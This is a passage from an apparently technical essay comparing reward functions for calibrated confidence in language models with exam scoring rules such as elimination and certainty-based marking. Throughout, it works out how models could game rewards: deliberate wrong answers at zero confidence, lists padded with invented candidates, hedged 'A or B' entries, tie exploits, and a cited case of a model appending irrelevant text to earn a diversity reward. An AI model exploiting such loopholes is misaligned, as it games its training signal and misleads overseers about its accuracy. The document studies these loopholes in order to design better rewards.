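They prove that every weakly safe reward has this form, apart from one fixed amount added for right answers and another for wrong ones, where the amount for right answers must be at least as large. Chandak and colleagues' extra point for a correct forecast is therefore harmless. The doubled Brier penalty breaks the rule because it equals twice the RLCR reward, with one point subtracted for every right answer. At low confidence, that subtraction is larger than anything a right answer can earn.

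To make a model abstain when its confidence is low, Tan and colleagues propose starting from a safe reward and subtracting its value at a chosen confidence t, so that a right answer earns f(c) − f(t) and a wrong one g(c) − g(t). For RLCR, abstaining is better below a threshold of 2t, not t as they state. If the model has probability p of being right and reports it honestly, its expected reward is (p − t)², while a deliberate failure with zero confidence earns t², so trying to answer correctly earns more only when p is above 2t. A designer who wanted a threshold of 0.5 and set t = 0.5 would get only the Brier score plus a constant of 0.25, and the Brier score alone is one of the rewards that drove accuracy to zero. Setting t = 0.25 would give the intended threshold.

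### Safe rewards differ in which mistakes they forgive

Every strictly safe reward is highest on average when the model states its honest probability, but the rewards differ in how much they deduct for stating a different one. For the answer "1931", RLCR deducts 0.04 on average whether the model states 0.7 or 0.3. The Brier-log hybrid deducts 0.055 for 0.7 and 0.032 for 0.3, so a model that can't judge its chances precisely does better to err on the low side. Moving weight towards low thresholds makes it better to err on the high side.

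Tan and colleagues built a series of safe rewards ranging from one bias to the other. The broad pattern held in training. On BigMath, Qwen2.5-3B's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 32 points with the correctness reward, 18 with the reward nearest to it in the series, and 2 with RLCR. But the finer ordering was unreliable. On HotpotQA-Modified, one reward designed to tolerate overconfidence left the model overconfident by only 1 point, compared with 6 for RLCR.

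Training with a safe reward can still result in lower accuracy. On DeepMath, Qwen2.5-3B reached 26% with the Brier-log hybrid, 41% with RLCR and 42% with the correctness reward. The model's average confidence was initially 93%, and its accuracy was 16%. Tan and colleagues suggest that a harsh penalty on overconfidence first favours low-confidence responses, which are less often right, so the model has fewer correct solutions to learn from.

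RLCR's weak incentive on hard questions may also contribute, and the hybrid roughly halves that incentive. An honest answer with a 10% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.01 under RLCR, 0.005 under the hybrid and 0.1 under the correctness reward. This fits Qwen3-4B's behaviour on the hard HotpotQA questions, where it gave up 27% of the time before training, 25% after RLCR and 6% after training with the correctness reward.

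### Every strictly safe reward favours a longer list

Tan and colleagues assume that each response contains one answer and do not discuss lists, so what follows is an inference from their best-effort condition.

Under a containment check, p is the coverage of the list, which never falls when the model adds a candidate. Best effort means that an honest model's expected reward never falls as p rises. Under a safe reward, a list therefore never has a lower expected reward than a single answer drawn from it. If the reward is strictly safe, every added candidate with some chance of being right increases the expected reward.

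The table applies this to the bridge question, with the model honestly stating its coverage each time.

| Reward | 1931 | 1931 or 1932 | All three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1 |
| RLCR | 0.25 | 0.64 | 1 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.15 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Correctness, doubled Brier penalty | 0 | 0.48 | 1 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.19 | 0.30 | 1 |

Most weakly safe rewards favour the longer list. A longer list leaves the expected reward unchanged only where right and wrong answers earn the same, which happens when the stated confidence is below every threshold that the reward counts. For example, if the lowest threshold is 0.5, a list that raises coverage from 0.2 to 0.4 doesn't change the expected reward, but a list that raises it to 0.8 does.

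No choice of f and g can avoid this. The reward depends only on the stated confidence and the grader's verdict, so at the same stated confidence, a list with an 80% chance of acceptance earns the same on average as a single answer with an 80% chance. Any pair of functions that made the list earn less would also make a model earn less for being more likely to be right, which is the flaw that leads to deliberate errors. The penalty for listing must come from a grader that rejects lists or from a term that counts the candidates.

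When the grader rejects every list, the single most likely answer is the best response under a safe reward, but not under a hackable one. Under the full logarithmic score, for example, "1931 or 1932, with probability 0" is certain to be marked wrong and scores 0, while an honest "1931" has an expected score of −0.19. A list therefore works as well as "Unknown" as a deliberately wrong answer.

The experiments can't show whether models would exploit a lenient grader in this way. On HotpotQA, an answer counted as correct if its ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference, was above 0.7. If that was the F1 version of the score, an answer listing two equally long candidates with no words in common, one of them correct, would score only 0.67 and fail.

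## Several answers with a probability on each

A designer can also let the model list several answers and require a probability for each. On the bridge question, the model would write "1931 at 0.5, 1932 at 0.3, 1934 at 0.2". Puri and colleagues train models to write such lists with a method called Multi-Answer RL.

### A fixed number of candidates

The prompt asks for exactly K different candidates after a single chain of thought, and most of the experiments use K = 3. The simpler version of the reward counts the correct candidates. The other version also asks for a confidence qᵢ in each candidate and subtracts the average squared error:

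reward = number of correct candidates − (1/K) × Σ (qᵢ − correctᵢ)²

With K = 1, this is the RLCR reward. When a question has only one correct answer, the first term effectively checks whether the list contains it.

The reward comes with two format rules. A response that repeats a candidate gets no reward. If the dataset has one correct answer per question, a response whose confidences add up to more than 1 loses the part of its reward for good formatting. A model that reports its true confidence in each candidate never breaks the second rule.

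If pᵢ is the chance that candidate i is right, the expected reward is

Σ pᵢ − (1/K) × Σ [pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + (qᵢ − pᵢ)²]

The last term is zero only when every stated confidence equals the probability the model assigns to that candidate. The rest increases with each pᵢ, so the model does best by naming its K most likely candidates and stating those probabilities.

This argument holds only if K is fixed. The table shows what would happen on the bridge question if the model could choose the length of its list.

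| Response, with honest probabilities | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| 1931 | 0.25 |
| 1931 and 1932 | 0.57 |
| All three years | 0.79 |
| All three years and two invented ones at 0 | 0.88 |

The reward rises in the first three rows because each year adds coverage. It rises in the last row even though the invented years can't be right, because the model predicts their failure perfectly and that lowers the average error. Seven invented years would bring the reward to 0.94. Fixing K prevents padding from changing the divisor, but a model that is certain of its answer still has to name two others.

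### Better lists, sometimes with a worse first answer

Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three kinds of task. DDXPlus gives a patient's symptoms and history, and the reference is a set of plausible diagnoses. HotPotQA-Modified, which again withholds some of the evidence, has one correct answer per question. MBPP consists of short programming tasks, for which several programs can be correct.

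They compared each model with one trained to give a single answer and sampled three times. Each cell in the table gives the result for single-answer training, then for three-answer training. For the single-answer models, "first answer" means one of the three samples.

| Task and reward | Correct answers per set | First-answer accuracy | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, correctness | 0.62 / 0.79 | 0.50 / 0.42 | 1,191 / 677 |
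| DDXPlus, with confidence | 0.65 / 0.77 | 0.55 / 0.43 | 1,378 / 510 |
| HotPotQA-Modified, correctness | 0.17 / 0.27 | 0.19 / 0.19 | 1,466 / 544 |
| HotPotQA-Modified, with confidence | 0.22 / 0.27 | 0.17 / 0.19 | 1,782 / 622 |
| MBPP, correctness | 0.98 / 1.35 | 0.29 / 0.49 | 512 / 235 |
| MBPP, with confidence | 0.89 / 1.38 | 0.27 / 0.48 | 518 / 251 |

The unit of the first measure is unclear. The paper's formula divides by K, which would make the measure a share, but the MBPP figures exceed 1 and must be counts. If the DDXPlus figures are shares, 77% of all candidates were correct but only 43% of first candidates were, which makes sense only if first candidates were judged by a stricter test.

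On DDXPlus, training on three answers lowered first-answer accuracy from 0.55 to 0.43. The reward may be partly responsible, because it counts correct candidates regardless of their order. But most of the loss seems to come from asking for three answers. When Puri and colleagues gave the three-answer prompt to the model trained on single answers with confidence, its first-answer accuracy dropped to 0.32, so three-answer training recovered about half of the loss. The model also reasons less about each answer, writing 510 tokens for the whole list, whereas the single-answer model writes about 460 for every sample.

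On MBPP, first-answer accuracy rose from 0.27 with single-answer training to 0.48 with three-answer training. More than one program can be correct, so the model earns the most reward by getting all three right, including the first. The 0.27 baseline is also weak, since the untrained model scored 0.37 when prompted for three programs with confidences. The gain from three-answer training is therefore closer to 0.11 than to 0.21.

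HotPotQA-Modified is the closest of the three to the bridge question. On it, the list contained the right answer more often than three separate samples did, and the first answer was no less accurate. The three-sample figure of 0.17 is odd, since three samples should include the right answer at least as often as one does (0.19). The rise from 0.22 to 0.27 is the safer comparison.

### Confidences that drift towards a total of 1

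The calibration results vary even more between tasks. The table gives the calibration error of the top answer.

| Task | One answer, correctness | One answer, RLCR | Three answers, correctness | Three answers, with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| HotPotQA-Modified | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| MBPP | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

On DDXPlus, the stated confidences are very reliable with either format. On HotPotQA-Modified, where only one candidate can be right, the confidence in the top answer is much less reliable than under single-answer RLCR.

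Puri and colleagues traced this to the model's strong tendency to make its confidences add up to 1. The list contains the right answer less than 30% of the time, so accurate confidences would usually add up to far less than 1. Exploration during training did not remove this tendency, as they had thought it might.

The habit can't be universal, though. The calibration error for the whole list is 0.44, so the average total probability can exceed the list's success rate by at most 0.44. If both sets of figures cover the same questions, the total averages at most about 0.71.

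Averaging the squared errors probably makes the habit harder to break. Suppose a question has ten equally likely answers and the model lists three. Its average reward is 0.21 if it states the true probability of 0.1 for each, and 0.16 if it states a third for each. More than tripling its stated confidence therefore lowers the reward by only 0.05. If the reward added the squared errors instead of averaging them, the same exaggeration would lower it by 0.16.

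### Rewarding any success in K separate tries

A related reward, pass@K, leaves each response with one answer and gives credit if any of K responses is right. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, then

pass@K = 1 − (1 − p)^K

A small increase in p raises pass@K by K(1 − p)^(K − 1) times as much. For K = 3, this factor is 2.43 when p is 0.1 and 0.03 when p is 0.9, so training concentrates on questions that the policy rarely solves. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) points out that the factor is K times the chance that the other K − 1 tries all fail. It also shows that a published method that adjusts GRPO's advantages to train for pass@K in effect maximizes a transformed version of pass@K.

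Several teams have found that training on pass@K can lower single-try accuracy. This is puzzling, because on any one question both measures rise with p. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) attributes the drop to conflicts between questions. An update that helps the policy on one question can hurt it on another, and pass@K gives extra weight to hard questions. If improving on those questions hurts the rest, pass@K can rise while average single-try accuracy falls.

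The bridge question shows how this could happen. Imagine many questions that look the same to the model, with 1931 correct in half of them, 1932 in 30% and 1934 in 20%. A policy that always answers 1931 is right on half the questions, however many tries it gets. The policy with the highest pass@3 answers 1931 about 48% of the time, 1932 about 33% and 1934 about 18%. At least one of its three tries is right on 73% of the questions, but a single try is right only 38% of the time.

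Listing candidates in one response avoids this conflict. A list of all three years always contains the right one, and its first entry can still be 1931. So a model can, at least in principle, cover several answers without the loss seen on DDXPlus.

Training that raises single-try accuracy can also reduce success over many tries. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats ordinary training as changing how often the policy uses each of a fixed set of strategies. It proves that once the strategies have specialized, any update that raises average single-try accuracy lowers success on at least one question. If the losses fall on the hardest questions, the untrained model overtakes the trained one when both get enough tries.

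Rewarding variety for its own sake is riskier than rewarding coverage. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, added a reward for responses that differ in meaning. When they combined it with a plain correctness check, the model learned to give the right answer first and then add irrelevant text to make its responses look different. They replaced the check with a learned reward model that scores quality.

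### A quadratic score for the whole list

When Chandak and colleagues trained a model to forecast with one name and one probability, they wrote that a forecaster should ideally report every guess, and left this for later. Several of the same researchers took it up in a benchmark. Goel, Chandak and colleagues (2026), in *FutureSim*, have agents read the news day by day and forecast events. For each question, an agent can name up to five outcomes, with probabilities that total at most 1. The score simplifies to

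score = 2 × q(true) − Σ qᵢ²

where q(true) is the probability given to the outcome that happened, or 0 if the agent did not list it. This equals the RLCR reward for each entry, added up over the list. It therefore differs from the reward that Puri and colleagues use only in adding the squared errors instead of averaging them. (Researchers studying examinations had analysed scores for several options by 1966.)

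The expected score is

Σ pᵢ² − Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)²

with the sums taken over the listed outcomes. The table applies it to the bridge question.

| Response | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 1931 at 0.5, 1932 at 0.3, 1934 at 0.2 | 0.38 |
| 1931 at 0.5, 1932 at 0.3 | 0.34 |
| 1931 at 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1931 at 1 | 0 |
| No outcome | 0 |

Each entry with an honest probability adds the square of that probability to the expected reward. Made-up years listed with a probability of 0 add nothing, so the designer doesn't have to set the length of the list. Goel and colleagues cap it at five only to reduce the amount of grading.

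The score is strictly proper, which here means that listing every candidate answer with its honest probability is the only best response. Naming only 1931 with full confidence, which is close to what a single-answer check encourages, scores no higher than naming nothing.

The score also works only if each entry makes one claim. A model could write "1931, 1932 or 1934" as a single entry at probability 1, and if the grader accepted it, the score would be 1 instead of 0.38. Even when lists are allowed, every entry therefore still needs a single-answer check.

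Goel and colleagues used the score to test agents, not to train them. On 330 questions about events from January to March 2026, the best agent, GPT-5.5, gave its highest probability to the right outcome 25% of the time. Many of the agents scored below zero and would have done better by naming no outcomes. Even GPT-5.5 was often overconfident, giving its top outcome a probability of at least 0.5 in 27.4% of its wrong final forecasts. An agent can score below zero only by stating probabilities far from the truth, so the results show how much agents could gain by stating more accurate probabilities, but not whether training on the score would teach them to do so.

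### Adding one committed answer

Someone who has to write a single year on a plaque needs the model to choose. A designer can ask for this in a separate field and reward it separately:

reward = w × (committed answer correct) + score of the list

The committed answer affects only the first term, and the stated probabilities affect only the second. The best response therefore commits to the most likely year and lists the model's actual probabilities. The table uses w = 1 and a single-answer check on the committed field.

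| Committed answer | List | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | Honest, all three years | 0.88 |
| 1931 | 1931 at 0.5 only | 0.75 |
| 1932 | Honest, all three years | 0.68 |
| 1931 | 1931 at 1 | 0.50 |
| 1931 or 1932 | Honest, all three years | 0.38 |

Any positive w gives the same best response, whereas RLCR needs a minimum weight on correctness. The list covers the same candidates whichever answer the model commits to, so the model gains nothing from a deliberate error. The single-answer check is still essential, because if the grader only tested whether the committed field contained the correct answer, "1931 or 1932" would raise the reward from 0.88 to 1.18.

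As with RLCR, a designer would have to leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation to keep the stated probabilities honest.

Another option is to have no separate field and treat the entry with the highest probability as the committed answer. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) analyses this approach for classifiers that choose among fixed classes, where the Brier score can rank a wrong forecast above a right one. In one example, a forecast with probabilities of 0.51, 0.49 and 0 whose top class is wrong scores better than one whose top class is right. The remedy is to add a penalty whenever the top class is wrong, which has the same effect on incentives as a reward whenever it is right.

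Ahmadian proves that the combined score is still strictly proper if a fixed order of the classes decides ties. This condition matters a good deal for answer listing. Suppose w = 1 and the grader counts a tie as correct when any of the tied answers is right. A model could then state one third for each year. The list score would fall only from 0.38 to 0.33, while the chance that the top answer is counted as correct would rise from 0.5 to 1, for a total of 1.33 instead of 0.88. The tie would let the model list several answers in the committed field. According to Ahmadian, the published code for an earlier version of the penalty resolves ties this way. That probably does little harm when choosing between finished classifiers, since exact ties are rare, but a model trained on the score could learn to produce them.

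Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, trained language models to list the possible answers with confidences that must total 1. The answer with the highest confidence becomes the model's final answer. On open-ended questions, a "None of the above" entry holds the combined probability of all the answers the model did not list. The model receives RLCR's reward for its final answer, or −1 if the confidences don't total 1.

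This reward encourages the model to report an honest probability only for its top answer. On the bridge question, "1931 at 0.5, 1932 at 0.3, 1934 at 0.2" earns 0.25 on average, and so does "1931 at 0.5, 1932 at 0.01, None of the above at 0.49". Choosing the entry with the highest confidence as the final answer can also cause a problem. If a model gives its best guess 0.1 and "None of the above" 0.8, the final answer is "None of the above". To have its guess chosen, the model would have to overstate the guess's probability or spread the remaining probability over many more entries.

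The lists still helped. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct after training, averaged over HotpotQA and a collection of clinical cases, both of which use open-ended questions.

| Format | Accuracy | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer with a confidence | 33.4% | 0.289 | 0.254 | 0.742 |
| Two answers with confidences | 33.7% | 0.213 | 0.153 | 0.752 |
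| Full distribution | 33.8% | 0.189 | 0.093 | 0.748 |

Accuracy and AUROC hardly changed, so the distribution mainly lowered overall confidence to match accuracy, without making the model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. But on multiple-choice questions, where the model can see every option, AUROC rose from 0.624 to 0.705.

Much of the benefit comes from the format rather than the reward. Before any training, asking the same model for a distribution instead of one confidence lowered its Brier score on the open-ended questions from 0.609 to 0.333. Without the "None of the above" entry, the score fell only to 0.476. A model without that entry has to make the probabilities of a few guesses total 1 even when all of them may be wrong, which is much like the tendency that Puri and colleagues found.

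The format suits mathematics less well, because a model working through a problem usually reaches one result and has no natural alternatives to list. On the competition problems in OlympiadBench, asking for a distribution lowered the untrained model's accuracy from 73.4% to 67.0%. Training raised it to 74.0%, about the same as the 73.7% for a model trained to give one answer with a confidence. The model trained to give a distribution had a slightly better Brier score (0.201 against 0.225).

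## Examinations that score students on stated certainty

Examiners have worked for decades on the choice students face between guessing and admitting doubt. A multiple-choice test lists the options, so students can't gain by inventing candidates, but a student who can't decide between two options has to pick one or leave the question blank. Researchers have offered such students other ways to answer and worked out which response earns the most marks, but students often choose a different one.

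### Striking out wrong options

In the 1950s, Clyde Coombs and colleagues proposed elimination scoring, in which students strike out the options they think are wrong. On a question with n options, students earn one point for each wrong option they strike out and lose n − 1 points if they strike out the right one. Dressel and Schmid had tried the reverse in 1953, with a free-choice test in which students could mark several options as possibly right.

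If an option has probability p of being right, striking it out earns on average

(1 − p) − p(n − 1) = 1 − np

With n options, a student raises their expected score by ruling out an option only when its probability of being correct is below 1/n. The points for different options add up, so the student can decide about each one separately. The best response is an honest list of the options that are more likely to be correct than a blind pick.

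The table gives the average score on the bridge question, first with only the three years as options and then with two more years that the student knows are wrong and strikes out.

| Years kept | Three options | Five options |
|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 1931 and 1932 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 1931, 1932 and 1934 | 0 | 2 |

The student's beliefs are the same in both columns, but the two extra options lower the threshold from 1/3 to 1/5, so a longer list becomes the better response. The usual instruction to eliminate the options students can identify as incorrect is also a poor guide to the best score. On the three-option question, a student who followed it literally would keep every year, because any of them could be right, and would earn nothing.

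The score can also be written as n points for keeping the right option, minus one point for each option kept. Dividing by n gives a containment check with a deduction of 1/n for each candidate. An open-ended question has no n, so a designer would have to choose the deduction directly. A deduction of 0.5 is enough to remove the gain from listing a second candidate, as it is when only extra answers are penalized. Here, though, even the first candidate raises the expected score only if its probability exceeds the deduction. One number would then set the threshold for abstaining and also remove the gain from listing several answers. Under a containment check, the penalty from Kalai and colleagues does not remove that gain.

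*Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* (Bond, Bodger and colleagues, 2013) compares two ways of answering multiple-choice questions. Life science students at Swansea University answered the same 25 five-option questions both ways, once by choosing a single answer, for 4 marks if right and −1 if wrong, and once by eliminating options. The 136 first-year students averaged 44.0% with single answers and 48.3% with elimination, and the 40 second-year students averaged 34.6% and 38.0%.

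The students may have scored higher without knowing more. Keeping one option under elimination scoring earns the same 4 or −1 as a single answer, so the format only gives students more ways to answer. A student who has narrowed five options to two equally likely ones averages 1.5 marks by guessing and gets 3 by keeping both. Just after the test, both year groups agreed that elimination let them hedge their bets and disagreed that single answers did.

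### Doubt that earned nothing extra

A later study at KU Leuven in Belgium tested a version of elimination scoring that gives less credit for keeping several options. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* (Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues, 2018) compared it with ordinary negative marking in real exams taken by 683 medical students, each of whom sat one exam under each rule. On questions with five options, students who kept the right one scored 1 point if they kept it alone, 3/8 if they kept two options, 1/6 if they kept three and 1/16 if they kept four. Students who struck out the right option always lost 1/4 point.

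Adding 1/4 to each of these marks and dividing by 5/4 gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, with 0 for striking out the right option. This is the 1/k credit under which a list never scores higher than the best single answer.

In each sitting, more than 95% of the students still expressed doubt by keeping several options on at least one question, and on average they did so on 15% to 19% of questions. Under negative marking they left about 5% to 11% of questions blank, even though the most likely of five options has at least a 20% chance of being right, so choosing it scores on average no less than the 0 for a blank. Under elimination they left about five percentage points fewer questions blank. Average exam scores did not differ significantly between the rules once the analysis adjusted for the students' other grades.

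Perhaps the students disliked risking a penalty, or wanted to answer honestly when doing so lost them few marks. Either way, the finding should not carry over to a model trained to maximise expected marks. Under the Leuven rule, such a model gains by naming one option whenever that option is even slightly more likely than the others. A designer who copied the exam's marks into a reward should therefore not expect the model to volunteer its doubts as the students did.

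### A probability for every option

A list of options does not show which one the student favours. In *A Logical Analysis of Guessing* (1966), Massengill and Shuford worked out the best strategy under six scoring systems and concluded that only stated probabilities reliably separate guessing from knowledge. They also argued that students can guess on fill-in-the-blank questions, contrary to the common view, because a student who thinks of several possible answers must choose among them, as on a multiple-choice question. A language model with several candidate dates for a bridge's opening is in the same position.

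The theory comes from *Admissible Probability Measurement Procedures* (Shuford, Albert and Massengill, 1966), which calls a procedure admissible if students get their highest expected score only by stating the probabilities they believe. Such a score is strictly proper. The paper proves that with more than two options, the only admissible score that depends solely on the probability given to the right answer is logarithmic. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* gives a short argument for this. Let f(x) be the score for giving the right answer probability x. If honesty is best, a student can't gain by shifting a little probability from one option to another, so p₁f′(p₁) = p₂f′(p₂) for whatever probabilities p₁ and p₂ the student believes those options have. Then x × f′(x) must be constant, so f must be a multiple of log x plus a constant.

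The drawback is that the logarithm has no lower limit. McCutcheon quotes Shuford and colleagues asking "how can one give a student a score of minus infinity?" Their practical answer was a truncated score of 1 + log₁₀ x, which stops falling at some small probability. Suppose it stops at 1%, where the score is −1. On the bridge question, a student would then average 0.55 by stating honest probabilities, 0.52 by putting a third on each year, and 0 by stating complete certainty in 1931. The floor slightly weakens the incentive for honesty, because a student would do best to state 0 for any single option with less than about a 2.7% chance.

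When students supply their own answers, Shuford and colleagues add a constant bonus to the score if the right answer is among those given, according to *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* by Tan and colleagues. A large enough bonus removes the gain from writing an answer such as "1066" and giving it a probability of 0. With the truncated score, the bonus must be at least 2, because at a stated probability of 0 a wrong answer earns 1 and a right one earns −1 before the bonus. Tan and colleagues later derived the same test at zero confidence for language models.

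The bonus is itself a containment check. It rewards any list that includes the correct answer, so it favours long lists over short ones. That is acceptable if the examiner wants every candidate with its probability, but not if the examiner wants a single answer.

### Whether probabilities make a test more reliable

Examiners wanted partial credit mainly to make tests more reliable, so that scores would separate students by knowledge more consistently and depend less on lucky guesses. Poizner, Nicewander and Gettys (1978) tested this in *Alternative Response and Scoring Methods for Multiple-Choice Items* by controlling what students knew. They gave 507 psychology students fact sheets on obscure subjects such as Kentucky rifles, with enough information to rule out one, two, three or four of five options. One group stated probabilities and earned the truncated logarithmic score. Another ranked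 the options from 5 to 1 and earned the rank they had given the right one. A third chose a single answer.

Probabilities and rankings both gave more reliable scores than single answers. The conditions were favourable, though, because the researchers had chosen a mix of knowledge levels that should, in theory, produce clear differences. In each group of 169, 106 students could only narrow the options to two, so under single-answer scoring most of the group had to guess between them. A second experiment, which used an ordinary vocabulary test, is better evidence, and it also found higher reliability for both methods. Elsewhere the results depended on the subject matter, and Ben-Simon, Budescu and Nevo (1997), in *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests*, found that no method was consistently better than the others.

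Ranking the options is an alternative that needs no special formula, because students always get the highest average score by putting the most likely option first and the least likely last. Ranking would also apply to a model choosing among fixed options, but the ranks don't show whether the top option has a 90% or a 30% chance of being correct.

### Three levels of certainty

Certainty-based marking requires much less from students than a full set of probabilities. In the version used at University College London, which Gardner-Medwin describes in *Confidence assessment in the teaching of basic science*, the student gives one answer and a certainty level of 1, 2 or 3.

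| Certainty level | Mark if right | Mark if wrong | Average mark | "1931", p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | p | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 4p − 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | −6 | 9p − 6 | −1.5 |

Level 2 has a higher expected mark than level 1 when 4p − 2 exceeds p, which happens above p = 2/3 (about 67%). Level 3 has a higher expected mark than level 2 when 9p − 6 exceeds 4p − 2, which happens above p = 0.8. The marks are the sum of three threshold rules of the kind Kalai and colleagues propose, with t = 0, 2/3 and 0.8. Each rule gives 1 mark for a right answer, and the penalties for a wrong one are 0, 2 and 4 respectively.

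A deliberate wrong answer at level 1 earns 0, while an honest attempt earns p on average, so the scheme doesn't reward failing on purpose. It would still reward listing under a containment check. Giving all three years at level 3 would earn 3 marks, six times the average for "1931" at level 1.

Gardner-Medwin reports in *Analysis of exams using certainty-based marking* that the scheme was used in 17 medical exams, each with more than 300 students. The online course software Moodle offers the same marks and thresholds, as described in *Using certainty-based marking*.

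### How students used the levels

Gardner-Medwin's first trial collected 107 anonymous practice sessions on 376 true/false questions in physiology. Students chose certainty level 1 for 26% of the questions, level 2 for 20% and level 3 for 48%, and skipped the rest. Their answers were right 56%, 71% and 83% of the time at the three levels, and each of these rates is in the range where that level gives the highest average score.

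He takes this as a sign of good calibration on average, which seems a little generous. If students had chosen level 3 only when they had more than an 80% chance of being right, many of those answers would have been nearly certain, and the average should have been well above 80%. It was 83%, so students probably overclaimed on a good many answers. In four sessions, they were right at level 3 far less often than the scheme requires, and no session showed significant underclaiming.

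In *Certainty-Based Marking on Multiple-Choice Items*, Wu, Vanerum and colleagues (2021) studied 334 physiotherapy students over six graded exams that used a finer certainty scale. They used a statistical model to estimate each student's chance of answering each question correctly, then compared it with the certainty the student reported. Students tended to understate their certainty to avoid a penalty when their chance was high, but took risks and overstated it when their chance was low.

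These results depend on how people feel about gains and losses, so they are poor predictions for a policy whose training averages rewards over thousands of responses. The designers' rounding of some penalties, which shifted the switching points slightly, is more relevant. At an 85% chance, for example, two neighbouring levels should have tied, but the lower earned 15.30 and the higher 15.25. Few students would notice a difference of 0.05, but training would fit a model to the actual marks, whatever thresholds the instructions announced.

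Examiners have also worried that penalties disadvantage women, who in some studies take fewer risks, though this concern has no counterpart in language models. In Gardner-Medwin's trial, men chose level 3 for 58% of questions and women for 31%, but men also got more answers right (71% against 64%), and the two sexes were almost equally accurate at each level. Bond and colleagues found no significant difference between the sexes. The first-year men scored nearly four points higher than the women in both formats, so elimination itself apparently made little difference. But both formats carried penalties, so the study can't show whether penalties disadvantage women. In the Leuven exams with negative marking, women left more questions blank than men in gynaecology and fewer in paediatrics.

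### Practice, pass marks and prizes

Students need time to learn an unfamiliar scoring rule. Bradbard and Green (1986), in *Use of the Coombs Elimination Procedure in Classroom Tests*, used elimination scoring for five tests in a statistics course with only 29 students. Guessing fell, and the effect grew over the grading period. In a trial by Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj (2022), *The Reliability and Medical Students’ Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking*, 78% of medical students called certainty-based marking fair and 94% called it useful, but they would have needed more practice before using it in graded exams.

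Models probably need practice with the scoring rule too, though for a different reason than students do. A student can read the rule and work out a response they have never tried, whereas reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model already produces. The model that stayed near a confidence of 10 out of 100 is an example of this limit. Students answer from what they believe, and *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing on expected multiple-choice test* (1980) shows that misinformed students always score worse on average than students who know nothing. Training, however, uses actual outcomes, so repeatedly losing marks can correct a model's overconfidence even if nobody explains the scoring to it.

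Better reporting of certainty may not increase knowledge. Hendriks, Bakker and colleagues (2019), in *Certainty-based marking in a formative assessment improves student course appreciation*, found that using certainty-based marking in practice tests made students like the course more but did not raise their final exam scores. Similarly, Damani and colleagues found that their calibration reward led to about the same accuracy on familiar questions as the correctness reward.

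A proper score also stops encouraging honesty if the student cares about something other than the average mark. Shuford and Brown (1974), in *Rationale of Computer-Administered Admissible Probability Measurement*, examined how pass marks and prizes might change behaviour. With certainty-based marking, a student who needs 3 more marks to pass and has one question left should claim level 3 even if they are only 50% sure of the answer, because only that level can earn enough marks.

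Standard GRPO can create a similar incentive because it divides by the standard deviation, which also pushed stated probabilities to extremes. If a model gives the same answer every time and has a 70% chance of being right, level 2 averages 0.8 marks and level 3 only 0.3. Training would still favour level 3, because it scores higher whenever the answer is right and the division removes the size of its extra loss when the answer is wrong.
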